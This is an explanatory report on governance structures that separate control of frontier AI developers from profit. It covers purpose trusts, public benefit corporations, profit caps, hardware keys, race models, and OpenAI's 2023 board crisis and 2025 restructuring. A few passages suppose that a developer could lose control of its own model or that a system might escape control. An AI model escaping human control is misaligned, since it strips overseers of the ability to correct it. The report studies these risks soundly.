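# Separating control of frontier AI developers from financial incentives: ownership structures and specialised hardware

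## What does it mean to separate control of an AI company from its profits?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. Both need very large sums from investors, who expect a return. Critics fear that the need to earn it will lead a developer to train or release a system that it should not. Structural separation is any lasting arrangement that gives control over dangerous decisions to people or organisations that do not profit from them. It can take several legal forms, some of which provide much less separation than their names suggest.

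The danger here is catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or worse. It does not include ordinary product harms, even grave ones. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim notes, for example, that OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging wrongful death and psychological manipulation. A court can at least order a company to pay for harms of that kind, but after a catastrophe there may be no court and no company with enough money to pay.

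A developer's exposure to this risk depends on a few decisions: whether to start or continue a training run; whether to use a new model inside the company, where it may write code or run experiments before any outsider has seen it; whether to release the model to customers; and whether to halt a run or withdraw a model already on sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and to resist business pressure. Structural separation concerns what would hold a company to such a promise if its leaders changed their minds or lost their jobs.

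### Why developers need so much capital

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that use as much power as a town. Serving the model to customers takes more. A developer has to reserve this computing capacity long before the income arrives. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion.

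The company must pay many of these bills whatever it decides about its models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay for its cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". A developer with such contracts must still pay for them if it delays a release and loses the income.

### Votes and profits

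Control rights are the power to decide what a company does, chiefly by electing and removing its directors. Cash-flow rights are the claim on its profits and on the proceeds if someone buys it. An ordinary share combines the two, giving its holder one vote and a slice of the profit. One reason to combine them is that people who bear the gains and losses have a motive to choose managers carefully. Another is that investors without votes have little protection against managers who waste their money. Gad Weiss of New York University, writing for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, observes that entrepreneurs, investors or both together control most start-ups, and that the usual structures exist to limit conflicts between investors and managers.

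Cash-flow rights are easily confused with control rights. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of the company that runs OpenAI's business but appoints every member of its board. On paper, the foundation therefore holds nearly all of what matters for control, though it may not use that power. Ebrahim reports this appointment power, yet concludes that the foundation has "given up nearly three-quarters of its control", which treats its 26% share of cash-flow rights as a measure of control.

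Lawyers have several tools for prising votes and profits apart.

Dual-class share structures give some shares more votes than others, so a minority owner can keep control. They are common among technology companies, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) finds precedents for Anthropic's version there and at the New York Times. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters but no claim on profit. They also have a financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million ordinary shares for each founder, some of them as options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but each would still have a fortune that depends on the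 company's value. Dual-class shares protect managers from other people's financial interests without removing the managers' own, so they do not by themselves achieve structural separation.

A nonprofit parent comes closer to separating control from profits. Nonprofits have no shareholders, and their board members may not take a share of the earnings. If a nonprofit holds the votes in a for-profit subsidiary, outsiders can invest without getting a vote. But the nonprofit usually owns stock too. The OpenAI Foundation puts its endowment at about $130 billion, and a board that hopes to give away that much money has some reason to care about the company's valuation.

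A purpose trust holds assets or votes to serve a stated purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), such a trust is valid without any identifiable beneficiary, and a person appointed in its terms may enforce it. A later wording, in the legal database Counsel Stack, calls this person an enforcer. If a company gives the trust a share with votes but no dividends, the trustees have control without a financial stake. Enforcement is weaker than in most trusts, which have beneficiaries who can take a careless trustee to court. A purpose trust relies heavily on its enforcer instead, and the people who write its terms can choose that person.

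A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both have this form. Becoming a PBC changes the directors' legal duty but not the shareholders' power to elect the board, even though people tend to mention PBCs alongside trusts and nonprofit parents.

### What directors owe, and who can sue

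In *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) restates the rule that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must pursue its purpose for the benefit of the corporation and its stockholders. This rule leaves directors more room for caution than people often assume when they think of companies as maximising profit. Weiss argues that directors can defend strict safety standards as a route to long-term value, and that they would probably be protected by the business judgment rule, under which judges decline to second-guess honest and informed decisions. Directors have less freedom when they sell control of the company, because the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, then requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders.

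The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. No Delaware court ruled on what this duty requires until 29 July 2026, thirteen years after the state created the form. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains that the judge held that directors selling control of a PBC must keep balancing these interests and cannot aim only for the best value for stockholders. The board of an AI company that is a PBC could therefore turn down the highest bidder because it distrusted the bidder's intentions, with much less legal risk than an ordinary company's board would face.

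The same law gives directors wide latitude in the other direction. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A director with a fortune in company shares who reads the safety report and then votes to release a risky model will very likely meet the standard.

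The public can't do much about it either. The statute expressly says that directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion. Listing lowered the threshold to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. A worried philanthropist could afford that, but would probably lose the case because the standard is lenient.

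The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may put safety ahead of profit, but little compels it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Whether the board makes such decisions depends on who its directors are, and therefore on who elects them.

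### An example with 101 shares

Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares, which carry all the profit, and one special share, which carries no profit but lets its holder elect the whole board. Outside investors own 60 of the ordinary shares, and founders and staff own the other 40. A purpose trust owns the special share.

The company has finished a model that its own testers find worrying. Releasing it now would bring in $1 billion of profit over the next year, and six more months of testing would cut that to $500 million. The delay would therefore cost $5 million per ordinary share, which comes to $300 million for the outside investors together and nothing for the trust.

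If the ordinary shares carried the votes, the investors' 60 would be enough to elect directors who favour release. Here the trustees elect the directors, the directors appoint and instruct the chief executive, and the chief executive gives or withholds the order. The trustees never make decisions about the model themselves. If the directors want to go ahead, the trustees' remedy is to replace them, which takes time and only helps if the trustees hear of the problem before the release, which they may well not. Weiss distinguishes a conflict problem, where people cut corners because they profit from it, from a competence problem, where they fail to notice the danger. Moving the votes to outsiders eases the conflict problem but may worsen the competence problem, since founders who work on the product every day know it better than trustees do.

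Under Anthropic's charter, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which lets it elect four of the company's seven directors but carries no economic rights. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

Suppose the company in the example has $300 million in the bank and its next training run will cost $2 billion. The investors cannot remove any directors, but they can decline to buy new shares. They can also offer the $2 billion on conditions, such as releasing the model this month or amending the charter so that the new shares elect three of the five directors. The trustees can refuse, but then the company cannot afford its next model. Trustees who care only about avoiding a catastrophe might accept that. Trustees who also want the company to stay at the frontier, perhaps because they think its rivals are more reckless,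 will be under pressure to agree to the investors' terms.

More ordinary companies make similar bargains. Venture funds had put almost $39 million into Fugue, a software start-up, and each could appoint a director. In 2021 the company failed to find a buyer and ran short of cash. A new investor agreed to lead a rescue only if the old preferred shares lost their privileges and the main stockholders signed a new voting agreement. His group invested roughly $8 million, less than the funds had, but the agreement gave it control of the board by letting holders of the new preferred stock choose three of the five directors. Laster observes that the funds could have blocked the deal or financed the company themselves, but they did neither.

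The PBC in the July 2026 ruling has a similar history. According to Simmerman and colleagues, it needed capital, and two existing investors supplied it through convertible debt that would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Former and current stockholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims. The public purpose in the company's charter did not prevent a change of owner.

OpenAI faced the same kind of pressure at a far larger scale. According to Ebrahim, it raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit form, and in October 2025 it reached an agreement to convert. Investors had no votes to change the company's structure, but they used the terms of new funding to bargain over it. Other considerations surely influenced the decision too, so the episode does not prove that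 the condition forced the conversion.

Investors' power to influence a company by withholding new money depends on how soon the company needs it. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and then raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). With $69.8 billion of its commitments due within twelve months, it could manage without new money from investors for a while, but to do so for the whole life of its contracts it would need a large and growing income from its models.

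### Four ways to separate

Special shares, trusts and nonprofit parents all move the votes. There are three other routes, and a developer or a government could combine them.

One approach is to limit investors' returns. Investors then gain nothing from profits above the limit and have less reason to push for them. OpenAI adopted such a cap in 2019. According to Ebrahim, Microsoft's share of profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment, so its first $1 billion could return at most $100 billion. A cap that high leaves most of the incentive in place, because an investor hoping to turn a twofold return into a fiftyfold one has as much reason to hurry as an investor with no cap. Weiss adds that large technology firms often invest for strategic reasons that a profit cap doesn't affect. Weiss also argues that an owner with capped returns gains less from the company's long-run value, which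 is the main reason a profit-seeking owner would support expensive safety work.

Another approach is to split the companies that supply chips, computing and models, so that no supplier owns part of the developer it serves and no single company runs every stage. These companies now have close financial ties. Amazon and Google each hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, The Tech Portal reports, while Anthropic plans to spend about $110 billion with each of them on cloud computing. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which design or make chips, all took part in a $26 billion private sale of shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic has a class of stock without general voting rights for such partners, which limits their power as shareholders. They could still have leverage as suppliers, because a developer needs chips about as much as it needs money.

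The last way to separate control from profits is to build the control into the chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip that reports, limits or licenses what the chip computes. Designers might, for instance, make chips that will not take part in a training run above a certain size unless someone outside the company supplies a digital key. They could put the function into general-purpose processors or into ASICs, which are chips designed for one kind of computation. If the mechanism resists tampering, a developer without the key could not start the run even if its directors changed their minds or its shareholders rewrote the charter. The choice of keyholder then matters as much as the choice of trustee does in the example, because a chip maker with the key would sell more chips each time it approved a larger run, while a public regulator would earn nothing from it.

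## Why might profit lead a developer to take too much risk, and when would separation help?

Most companies have a financial reason not to hurt people, because accidents lead to lawsuits and lost customers. The case for structural separation starts from harms too large for this incentive to prevent. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, presents the dangers of AI as negative externalities, or costs that a company's business imposes on outsiders. It links the unusual governance of AI companies to their founders' doubts about the profit motive.

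### Losses that stop at the company's assets

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only the money they put into a company. If a court awards damages larger than everything the company owns, the company goes bankrupt and the victims are not paid the rest. The rule is useful because few people would buy shares in a business run by strangers if they might lose their houses over its debts. It does little harm when a company's assets are large compared with the damage it could do, but the damage from a catastrophe could far exceed any developer's assets.

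Suppose a developer can release a model now or wait until its testers have removed a danger they suspect. Releasing now earns an extra $100 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The developer can lose at most $1 billion, which is all it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million and it releases the model. Society's expected loss is $500 million, so a controller who counts the harm to everyone would wait.

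The developer would wait only if the chance of harm were above 10%, whereas the controller would wait at anything above 0.2%. Structural separation therefore changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between 0.2% and 10%. Below that range both would release, and above it even a board that cared only about profit would wait, because releasing would put the company at risk. A company with less to lose would take larger risks. If the developer had only 200 left to lose, it would release at any chance of harm up to 50%.

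Lawmakers could require insurance or make shareholders personally liable. Either would raise the developer's potential loss above 1,000, though never to the scale of a catastrophe. A profit-seeking developer also ignores other people's gains, which can make it too cautious. If customers gained 600 more from early release than they paid for it, a controller who counted everyone's gains and losses would release early.

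### Work that nobody can measure

So far we have treated the developer as a single decision-maker. Real developers have executives and researchers, who often hold shares or options. Even owners who cared about safety might get too little of it from these employees.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer and a worker with several tasks. The employer sees only rough measures of what the worker does, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measure. The worker dislikes risk and divides effort between the tasks to suit the bonuses. Given that response, the best contract maximises the surplus that the two share:

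B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here t is the effort on each task, B the benefit to the employer and C the worker's cost of effort. The last term is the cost of making pay uncertain, where α stands for the bonus rates, Σ for the noise in the measures and r for the worker's dislike of risk. In the main version C depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

When a valuable task is hard to measure, it can be best for an employer to pay no bonus, even for other tasks that it can measure well. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers. A bonus for test scores may raise the scores but lead teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

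AI developers have a similar problem. Revenue and benchmark scores are easy to measure. Safety work is harder to measure because its success mostly consists of accidents not happening, and a careless developer can also avoid accidents by luck. The value of shares depends on what investors can see, so staff who hold them have a reason to neglect work that investors can't see.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong bonuses, and the other the remaining tasks. This supports paying a fixed salary to whoever judges an AI system's safety and keeping that person away from sales targets. A release decision is harder to divide because it concerns both money and danger. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that employers can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected task. A ban on launching an AI system before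 certain tests would be such a restriction.

### What the rules leave out

However, a list of compulsory tests may not be enough, because nobody can write down every way to cut corners. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem for public services. In the model, a government that wants a service, such as a prison, can either employ a manager or hire a contractor who controls the building. Either can put effort into cutting costs and into improving quality. Cutting costs also lowers quality in ways the contract does not mention, for instance when a prison hires cheaper guards. The government and the provider can both see this happening, but neither can prove it to a court.

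Let c(e) be the saving from effort e spent cutting costs, and b(e) the resulting loss of quality. The contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the quality loss, so it cuts costs until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of cost, where c′(e) = 1. The socially best level of effort is lower, where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. A government employee needs approval for any change and receives at most half of the net gain, so the employee has less reason to cut costs but also less reason to improve quality. Contractors are generally cheaper, and their quality may be better or worse. The case for keeping the service in-house is stronger when cost-cutting does more damage.

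Hart and colleagues note that regulation works like an incomplete contract, so the argument also applies to a private developer under safety rules. Whoever holds the control rights decides everything the rules do not cover. If a rule requires a developer to test for dangerous behaviour but does not specify how thoroughly, the developer's board decides how many people do the testing and for how long.

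The model assumes that the damage from cost-cutting never exceeds the saving, and that everybody can pay what they owe. Skipping a test that would have prevented a catastrophe, in order to save 10 million, breaks both assumptions, so the case for moving control is stronger than the model implies. But the basic version also assumes that the government wants exactly what society wants, a standard that would be hard for any board of trustees to meet.

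Nonprofit status is a milder remedy. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) examines why even a selfish founder would choose it. In the model, a customer pays in advance and the founder then chooses a level of quality that no court can verify. Shoddy work saves money but damages the founder's reputation or troubles their conscience. The founder of an ordinary firm can keep the money saved, while the founder of a nonprofit can spend it only on perquisites, such as better offices or shorter hours, which are worth less than cash.

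Suppose a founder values a dollar of perquisites at 60 cents, and skipping a check saves $100 but brings guilt and lost reputation that the founder counts as an $80 loss. The founder of an ordinary firm would skip the check, but the founder of a nonprofit, who can take the saving only as perquisites worth $60, would carry it out. Customers who expect this will pay more, which is why a selfish founder might choose nonprofit status.

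This only works on founders who have some conscience or reputation to lose. If the 80 were zero, both would skip the check. The model also assumes that the victims are customers, employees or donors, who can reward a trustworthy firm with better terms. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no dealings with the developer, so it could not get better terms from them in return for restraint.

Glaeser and Shleifer show that nonprofit status becomes less attractive as profits rise, and that it is a credible promise only if the founder cannot later convert the firm and collect the money. OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form fits the prediction, though other explanations fit too. Perquisites may also be unusually tempting in AI research, because a scientist who cannot take the profits home can spend them on more chips and a larger training run, and may value that almost as much.

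### When a rival will release anyway

Suppose the developer with the suspect model has a rival that will release a similar one with probability 0.9, whatever the developer does. The rival's model carries the same 1% risk from the same danger, and the harm can happen only once, so a second release adds no expected harm. Waiting then matters only if the rival holds back, which has a probability of 0.1. It therefore averts a tenth of the 500 in expected harm, or 50, and gives up 100. A disinterested controller would also release the model if it counted that 100 as a real gain, perhaps because the money would pay for safety research.

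The competition objection to structural separation is that taking control away from people who profit may change nothing, because a race gives even public-spirited people a reason to hurry.

The competition objection is much stronger for some catastrophes than for others, because it depends heavily on the assumption that the danger is shared. That assumption is reasonable if both models could teach an amateur to make the same weapon, since releasing either one would be enough. It is less reasonable if the fear is that a developer loses control of its own model, because each model could go wrong separately. With independent 1% risks, waiting would avert about 495, nearly as much as with no rival, and the controller would wait.

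*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by the AI-risk researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the race between developers. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 minus "enmity", which measures how much the team minds losing. More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, better information about the teams' capabilities can each increase the danger.

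A case with two teams shows why. Suppose they know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If enmity is 1, a rival's victory is worth nothing to the follower, so it will overtake whenever it can do so with a safety level above zero. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its own safety level at 0.2 or below, which means at least an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader stays ahead is its lead divided by the enmity. That is 0.5 at an enmity of 0.4, and at an enmity of 0.2 or below the leader can be completely safe.

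If the two teams differ in enmity, the follower's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be. Giving the follower a disinterested board would therefore make the leader safer, while giving the leader one would do little as long as the follower's investors expected to lose everything by coming second. The figures shouldn't be taken too literally, because the model assumes one race with one winner, whereas real developers release many AI systems and can learn from each other's accidents.

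One reply to the competition objection is that the leading developer often has time to test before a rival catches up. If the rival is a year behind and the tests take six months, the rival is unlikely to release during testing, so waiting averts nearly the full 500. In the example, the controller should wait if it thinks the chance of the rival releasing in that time is below 80%. The lead helps only if the controller is willing to use it for testing, and a profit-seeking board would release early even with no rival close behind.

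Developers could also coordinate, and here separation could matter a great deal. Suppose two developers are in the same position and again share the danger. If profit-seekers control both, each releases regardless of what the other does, because 100 is more than 10, so an agreement to wait would need outside enforcement. Disinterested controllers would each release if they were sure the other would, but each would rather wait if the other waits, since 500 is more than 100. Each need only be more than 20% confident that the other will wait. An agreement between them could hold without penalties, provided that each could check what the other was doing and no third company undermined it.

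A developer may also wait to avoid putting pressure on its rivals to release. The example fixed the rival's chance of release at 0.9, but rivals watch and respond to each other. If waiting lowered that chance to 0.7, it would avert 150 and be worth the cost. But waiting could also raise the chance, if the rival rushed to win the customers the developer had left unserved.

### Motives other than money

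People also take risks for prestige. A scientist who owns no shares may badly want to be first, and would bear only a tiny part of any harm. The original calculation looks much the same if prestige replaces the 100. Moving the votes to a nonprofit does not help if the people who run it want the same recognition.

Ideology can lead a developer to take too much risk even when they count all the harm. Someone who believes that AI will soon cure most diseases may still release a model because they think delay would also lead to deaths. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% will calculate an expected harm of 50 and release the model with a clear conscience. Removing a financial stake does not correct a mistaken belief, but it may make one less likely, since a person with a fortune in the company has a motive to accept a low estimate of the risk.

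Separation may affect fear of rivals less than any other motive for taking too much risk. A trustee who thinks a competitor or a foreign government would be more reckless has a reason to hurry even with no financial stake. Trustees who take the post for the sake of the mission may feel this fear more strongly than investors do.

Many investors also have the strategic motives that a profit cap does not affect. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, cites market data showing that deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11% put financial returns above strategic aims, such as early access to technology or new demand for the parent company's products. These strategic aims are still largely ways to make a profit, but the parent company earns it through its own business.

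Removing a controller's financial stake also does not determine how the controller will use its power. Weiss quotes the law scholar Roberto Tallarita, who doubts that directors whom investors cannot fire will therefore choose what is best for society. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that such guardians at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

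### Controllers who know too little or have no reason to act

A controller with no stake in the company gains nothing from either allowing or preventing a reckless release. In the example, good judgement saves society an expected 500 but earns the controller nothing, even though it requires the hard work of reading test reports and arguing with a confident chief executive. A worker on a fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model likewise puts in effort only if they find the work somewhat rewarding in itself. A lazy controller will tend to approve whatever management proposes, while a frightened one may refuse everything because the public would blame it for a disaster and give it little credit for a useful product.

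Outsiders know the product less well than its founders do, and how serious this competence problem is depends on the kind of knowledge needed. Weiss distinguishes technical skill (understanding how a system works and might escape control) from policy skill (understanding what it could do to society). If an AI system controls nuclear missiles, anyone can see how bad a failure would be, but it is hard to judge how likely one is. Software that picks music may be technically simple, but its effects on culture are hard to foresee. The founders' advantage is mainly technical, and catastrophic risk often resembles the missile case more closely.

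Asking the founders for advice only partly solves the problem. If a founder who would profit from a release warns against it, the directors have good reason to believe the warning. But if the same founder calls the model safe, the directors cannot easily tell whether the founder is speaking from knowledge or self-interest, and they may block a safe product. Weiss concludes that profit-seeking founders might be the better decision-makers where safety depends mainly on technical skill. His argument best fits a young start-up with an unfinished product. At a large developer, hundreds of employees may know of a problem, and trustees with their own technical staff and a right to see test results could narrow the gap between what they know and what the founders know.

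### Pressure on a controller who means well

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that divide control and cash flows so that the public interest comes before profit. He calls the outsiders who receive control "alignment stewards". His paper argues from theory because he considers OpenAI and Anthropic too small a sample to generalise from. Its most useful example is of a steward who is both honest and well informed.

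A start-up has one product and depends on an investor for cash. Adding a safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 but reduce profit slightly. The investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless the start-up releases the product at once. The steward will release a product if, and only if, its net value to society is positive.

| Net value without the feature | Net value with it | Steward's choice without the threat | Steward's choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
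|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release, and the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

The steward in the last row gives in because an imperfect product is better for society than none. Only a "fundamentalist", Weiss's term for someone who would minimise risk no matter what else was lost, could ignore investors completely. They would also block products that do more good than harm.

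How much this matters for catastrophic risk depends on competition. In the earlier example, with no rival about to release, early release has a net value of 100 − 500, or −400. An honest steward would let the company close rather than release early, so the threat fails. If a rival will probably create the same danger anyway, the net value becomes 100 − 50, or 50, and the steward gives in. Investors therefore have the most power over a well-meaning controller who believes restraint is futile. The threat also works only if investors are willing to carry it out, which would destroy the value of their own shares.

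Weiss's analysis of profit caps similarly shows how a cap can lead a shareholder to oppose a safety feature. Two shareholders each own half of a start-up that they expect to sell for $100 million. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the price to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, so it adds $5 million on average. A shareholder without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. A shareholder capped at $50 million would receive $50 million if the price rises and $45 million if it falls. That is an expected loss of $2.5 million, so this shareholder opposes the feature unless public spirit outweighs the loss. A shareholder with a $5 million cap would be indifferent, and a $500 million cap would have no effect. The $50 million cap discourages financial risk whether it comes from a safety feature or from a reckless gamble with similar odds.

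These structures also have drawbacks for the company. Venture investors usually want a say over when a start-up is sold, and Weiss expects them to pay less for shares if a steward has that power instead. Founders may work less hard for a company that can dismiss them on debatable safety grounds, and staff may prefer employers that offer uncapped shares. A company can avoid most of these drawbacks by adopting a weak version, but that does little for safety. In his summary for ECGI, Weiss suggests that such structures may work better as public relations than as enforcement.

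Weiss judges aligned structuring "very fragile" but not inherently defective. It is most likely to work at a company that does not depend on any one investor, founder or supplier of computing power, and that has unusually competent stewards and technology outsiders can understand. Famous start-ups can also impose terms that ordinary ones cannot. Weiss counts slower innovation as a loss to society however risky the technology is. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe would count some of that delay as a benefit, as long as a less careful rival did not use it to catch up.

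## How does OpenAI's nonprofit control its business, and has it used that control?

OpenAI has kept its business under a nonprofit since 2019, giving it the longest record of structural separation among the frontier developers. A committee of the nonprofit's board has delayed at least two models, apparently without opposition. But when the full board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, pressure from people who had no vote on the decision forced it to reinstate him within days.

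### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most paid work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and staff could earn profits up to a limit. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary's management, so the nonprofit's board could decide anything the business did, including what to release and who should be chief executive.

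Under a 100-fold cap like Microsoft's, an investor who put in $1 billion would keep the whole return if it came to $50 billion. If it came to $1 trillion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $900 billion. The cap therefore cost investors nothing unless their money grew more than a hundredfold. Its effect was to settle in advance who would own the wealth if OpenAI built AGI and earned a large part of the world's income.

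The cap also gave the nonprofit a financial interest in how far and how fast OpenAI went, even under the original structure. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's later changes, the nonprofit held only about 2% of the equity on 2023 figures, plus the right to all profit above the caps. It would have earned little if OpenAI were merely successful, but a vast amount if OpenAI transformed the economy.

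### How the board lost in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023). Four of the six directors had voted to remove him. They said he had not been consistently candid with them and explained little else. Their legal position was about as strong as a board's can be, because investors could not vote them out and the directors chose their own successors.

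According to press accounts at the time, the directors came under pressure from employees, Microsoft and investors. Many of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees held equity in the business and could have sold some of it in a planned sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing, then offered Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman a new research group that their colleagues could join. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join it unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Investors pushed for the same outcome, and some looked into suing.

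These pressures reinforced each other. An employee who quits in protest normally gives up a salary, but Microsoft was offering to replace it. Staying under the old board might have meant losing the share sale, so signing the letter carried little risk and could save employees a good deal of money. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the unexplained decision surely moved people too, and nobody knows how many would have signed without the equity.

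The directors also could not have stopped the work by holding out. Weiss's honest steward could at least prevent a dangerous release by letting the company close, but OpenAI's researchers would have gone on to build similar models at Microsoft, an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it. Even directors who cared only about safety therefore had a good reason to settle.

Under the settlement, Altman came back and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became the board's chair. The nonprofit kept all its control rights.

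A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So the staff and investors overrode a decision about who should run the company. They might have been less willing to fight a three-month delay to a model, particularly if the directors had published evidence that it was dangerous. The episode is still a serious warning for any arrangement that relies on the power to replace managers, because using that power is the most likely to turn the whole workforce against the board.

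### The agreements of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become an ordinary charity, with a minority stake in the business and programmes in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object. California's supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) dates the start of Delaware's review to 9 October 2024, just after news of the plan emerged. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

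OpenAI completed what it calls its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with the same mission. California set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025). Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs this approval to create other stock that votes on directors, except shares issued in acquisitions.

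Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, though stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Such a vote would be hard to win without the Foundation's support. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at closing as 26% for the Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft and 47% for everybody else. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, roughly nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to support it, so Microsoft could block it by voting against it as well. Even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so the other stockholders could not install a director of their own.

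For safety decisions, the agreements impose a stricter duty than the balancing the Delaware statute requires. OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A director who voted for a risky release because a delay would hurt the share price would be breaking this rule.

Few directors would give that as their reason, though. They could argue that an early release serves the mission because the company needs revenue to reach AGI before a less careful rival. The rule does not exclude this argument, and a director might well sincerely believe it. The rule's scope also depends on which issues count as safety and security, and OpenAI has not publicly described how it decides this. Not For Private Gain criticises the duty for not explicitly covering other decisions where money and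 mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) applies the rule most directly. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, the SSC could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it. A board resolution that September gave it authority to oversee safety in model development and deployment. The 2025 agreements keep it as a committee of the Foundation and require a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Without that last provision, managers could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed its tests.

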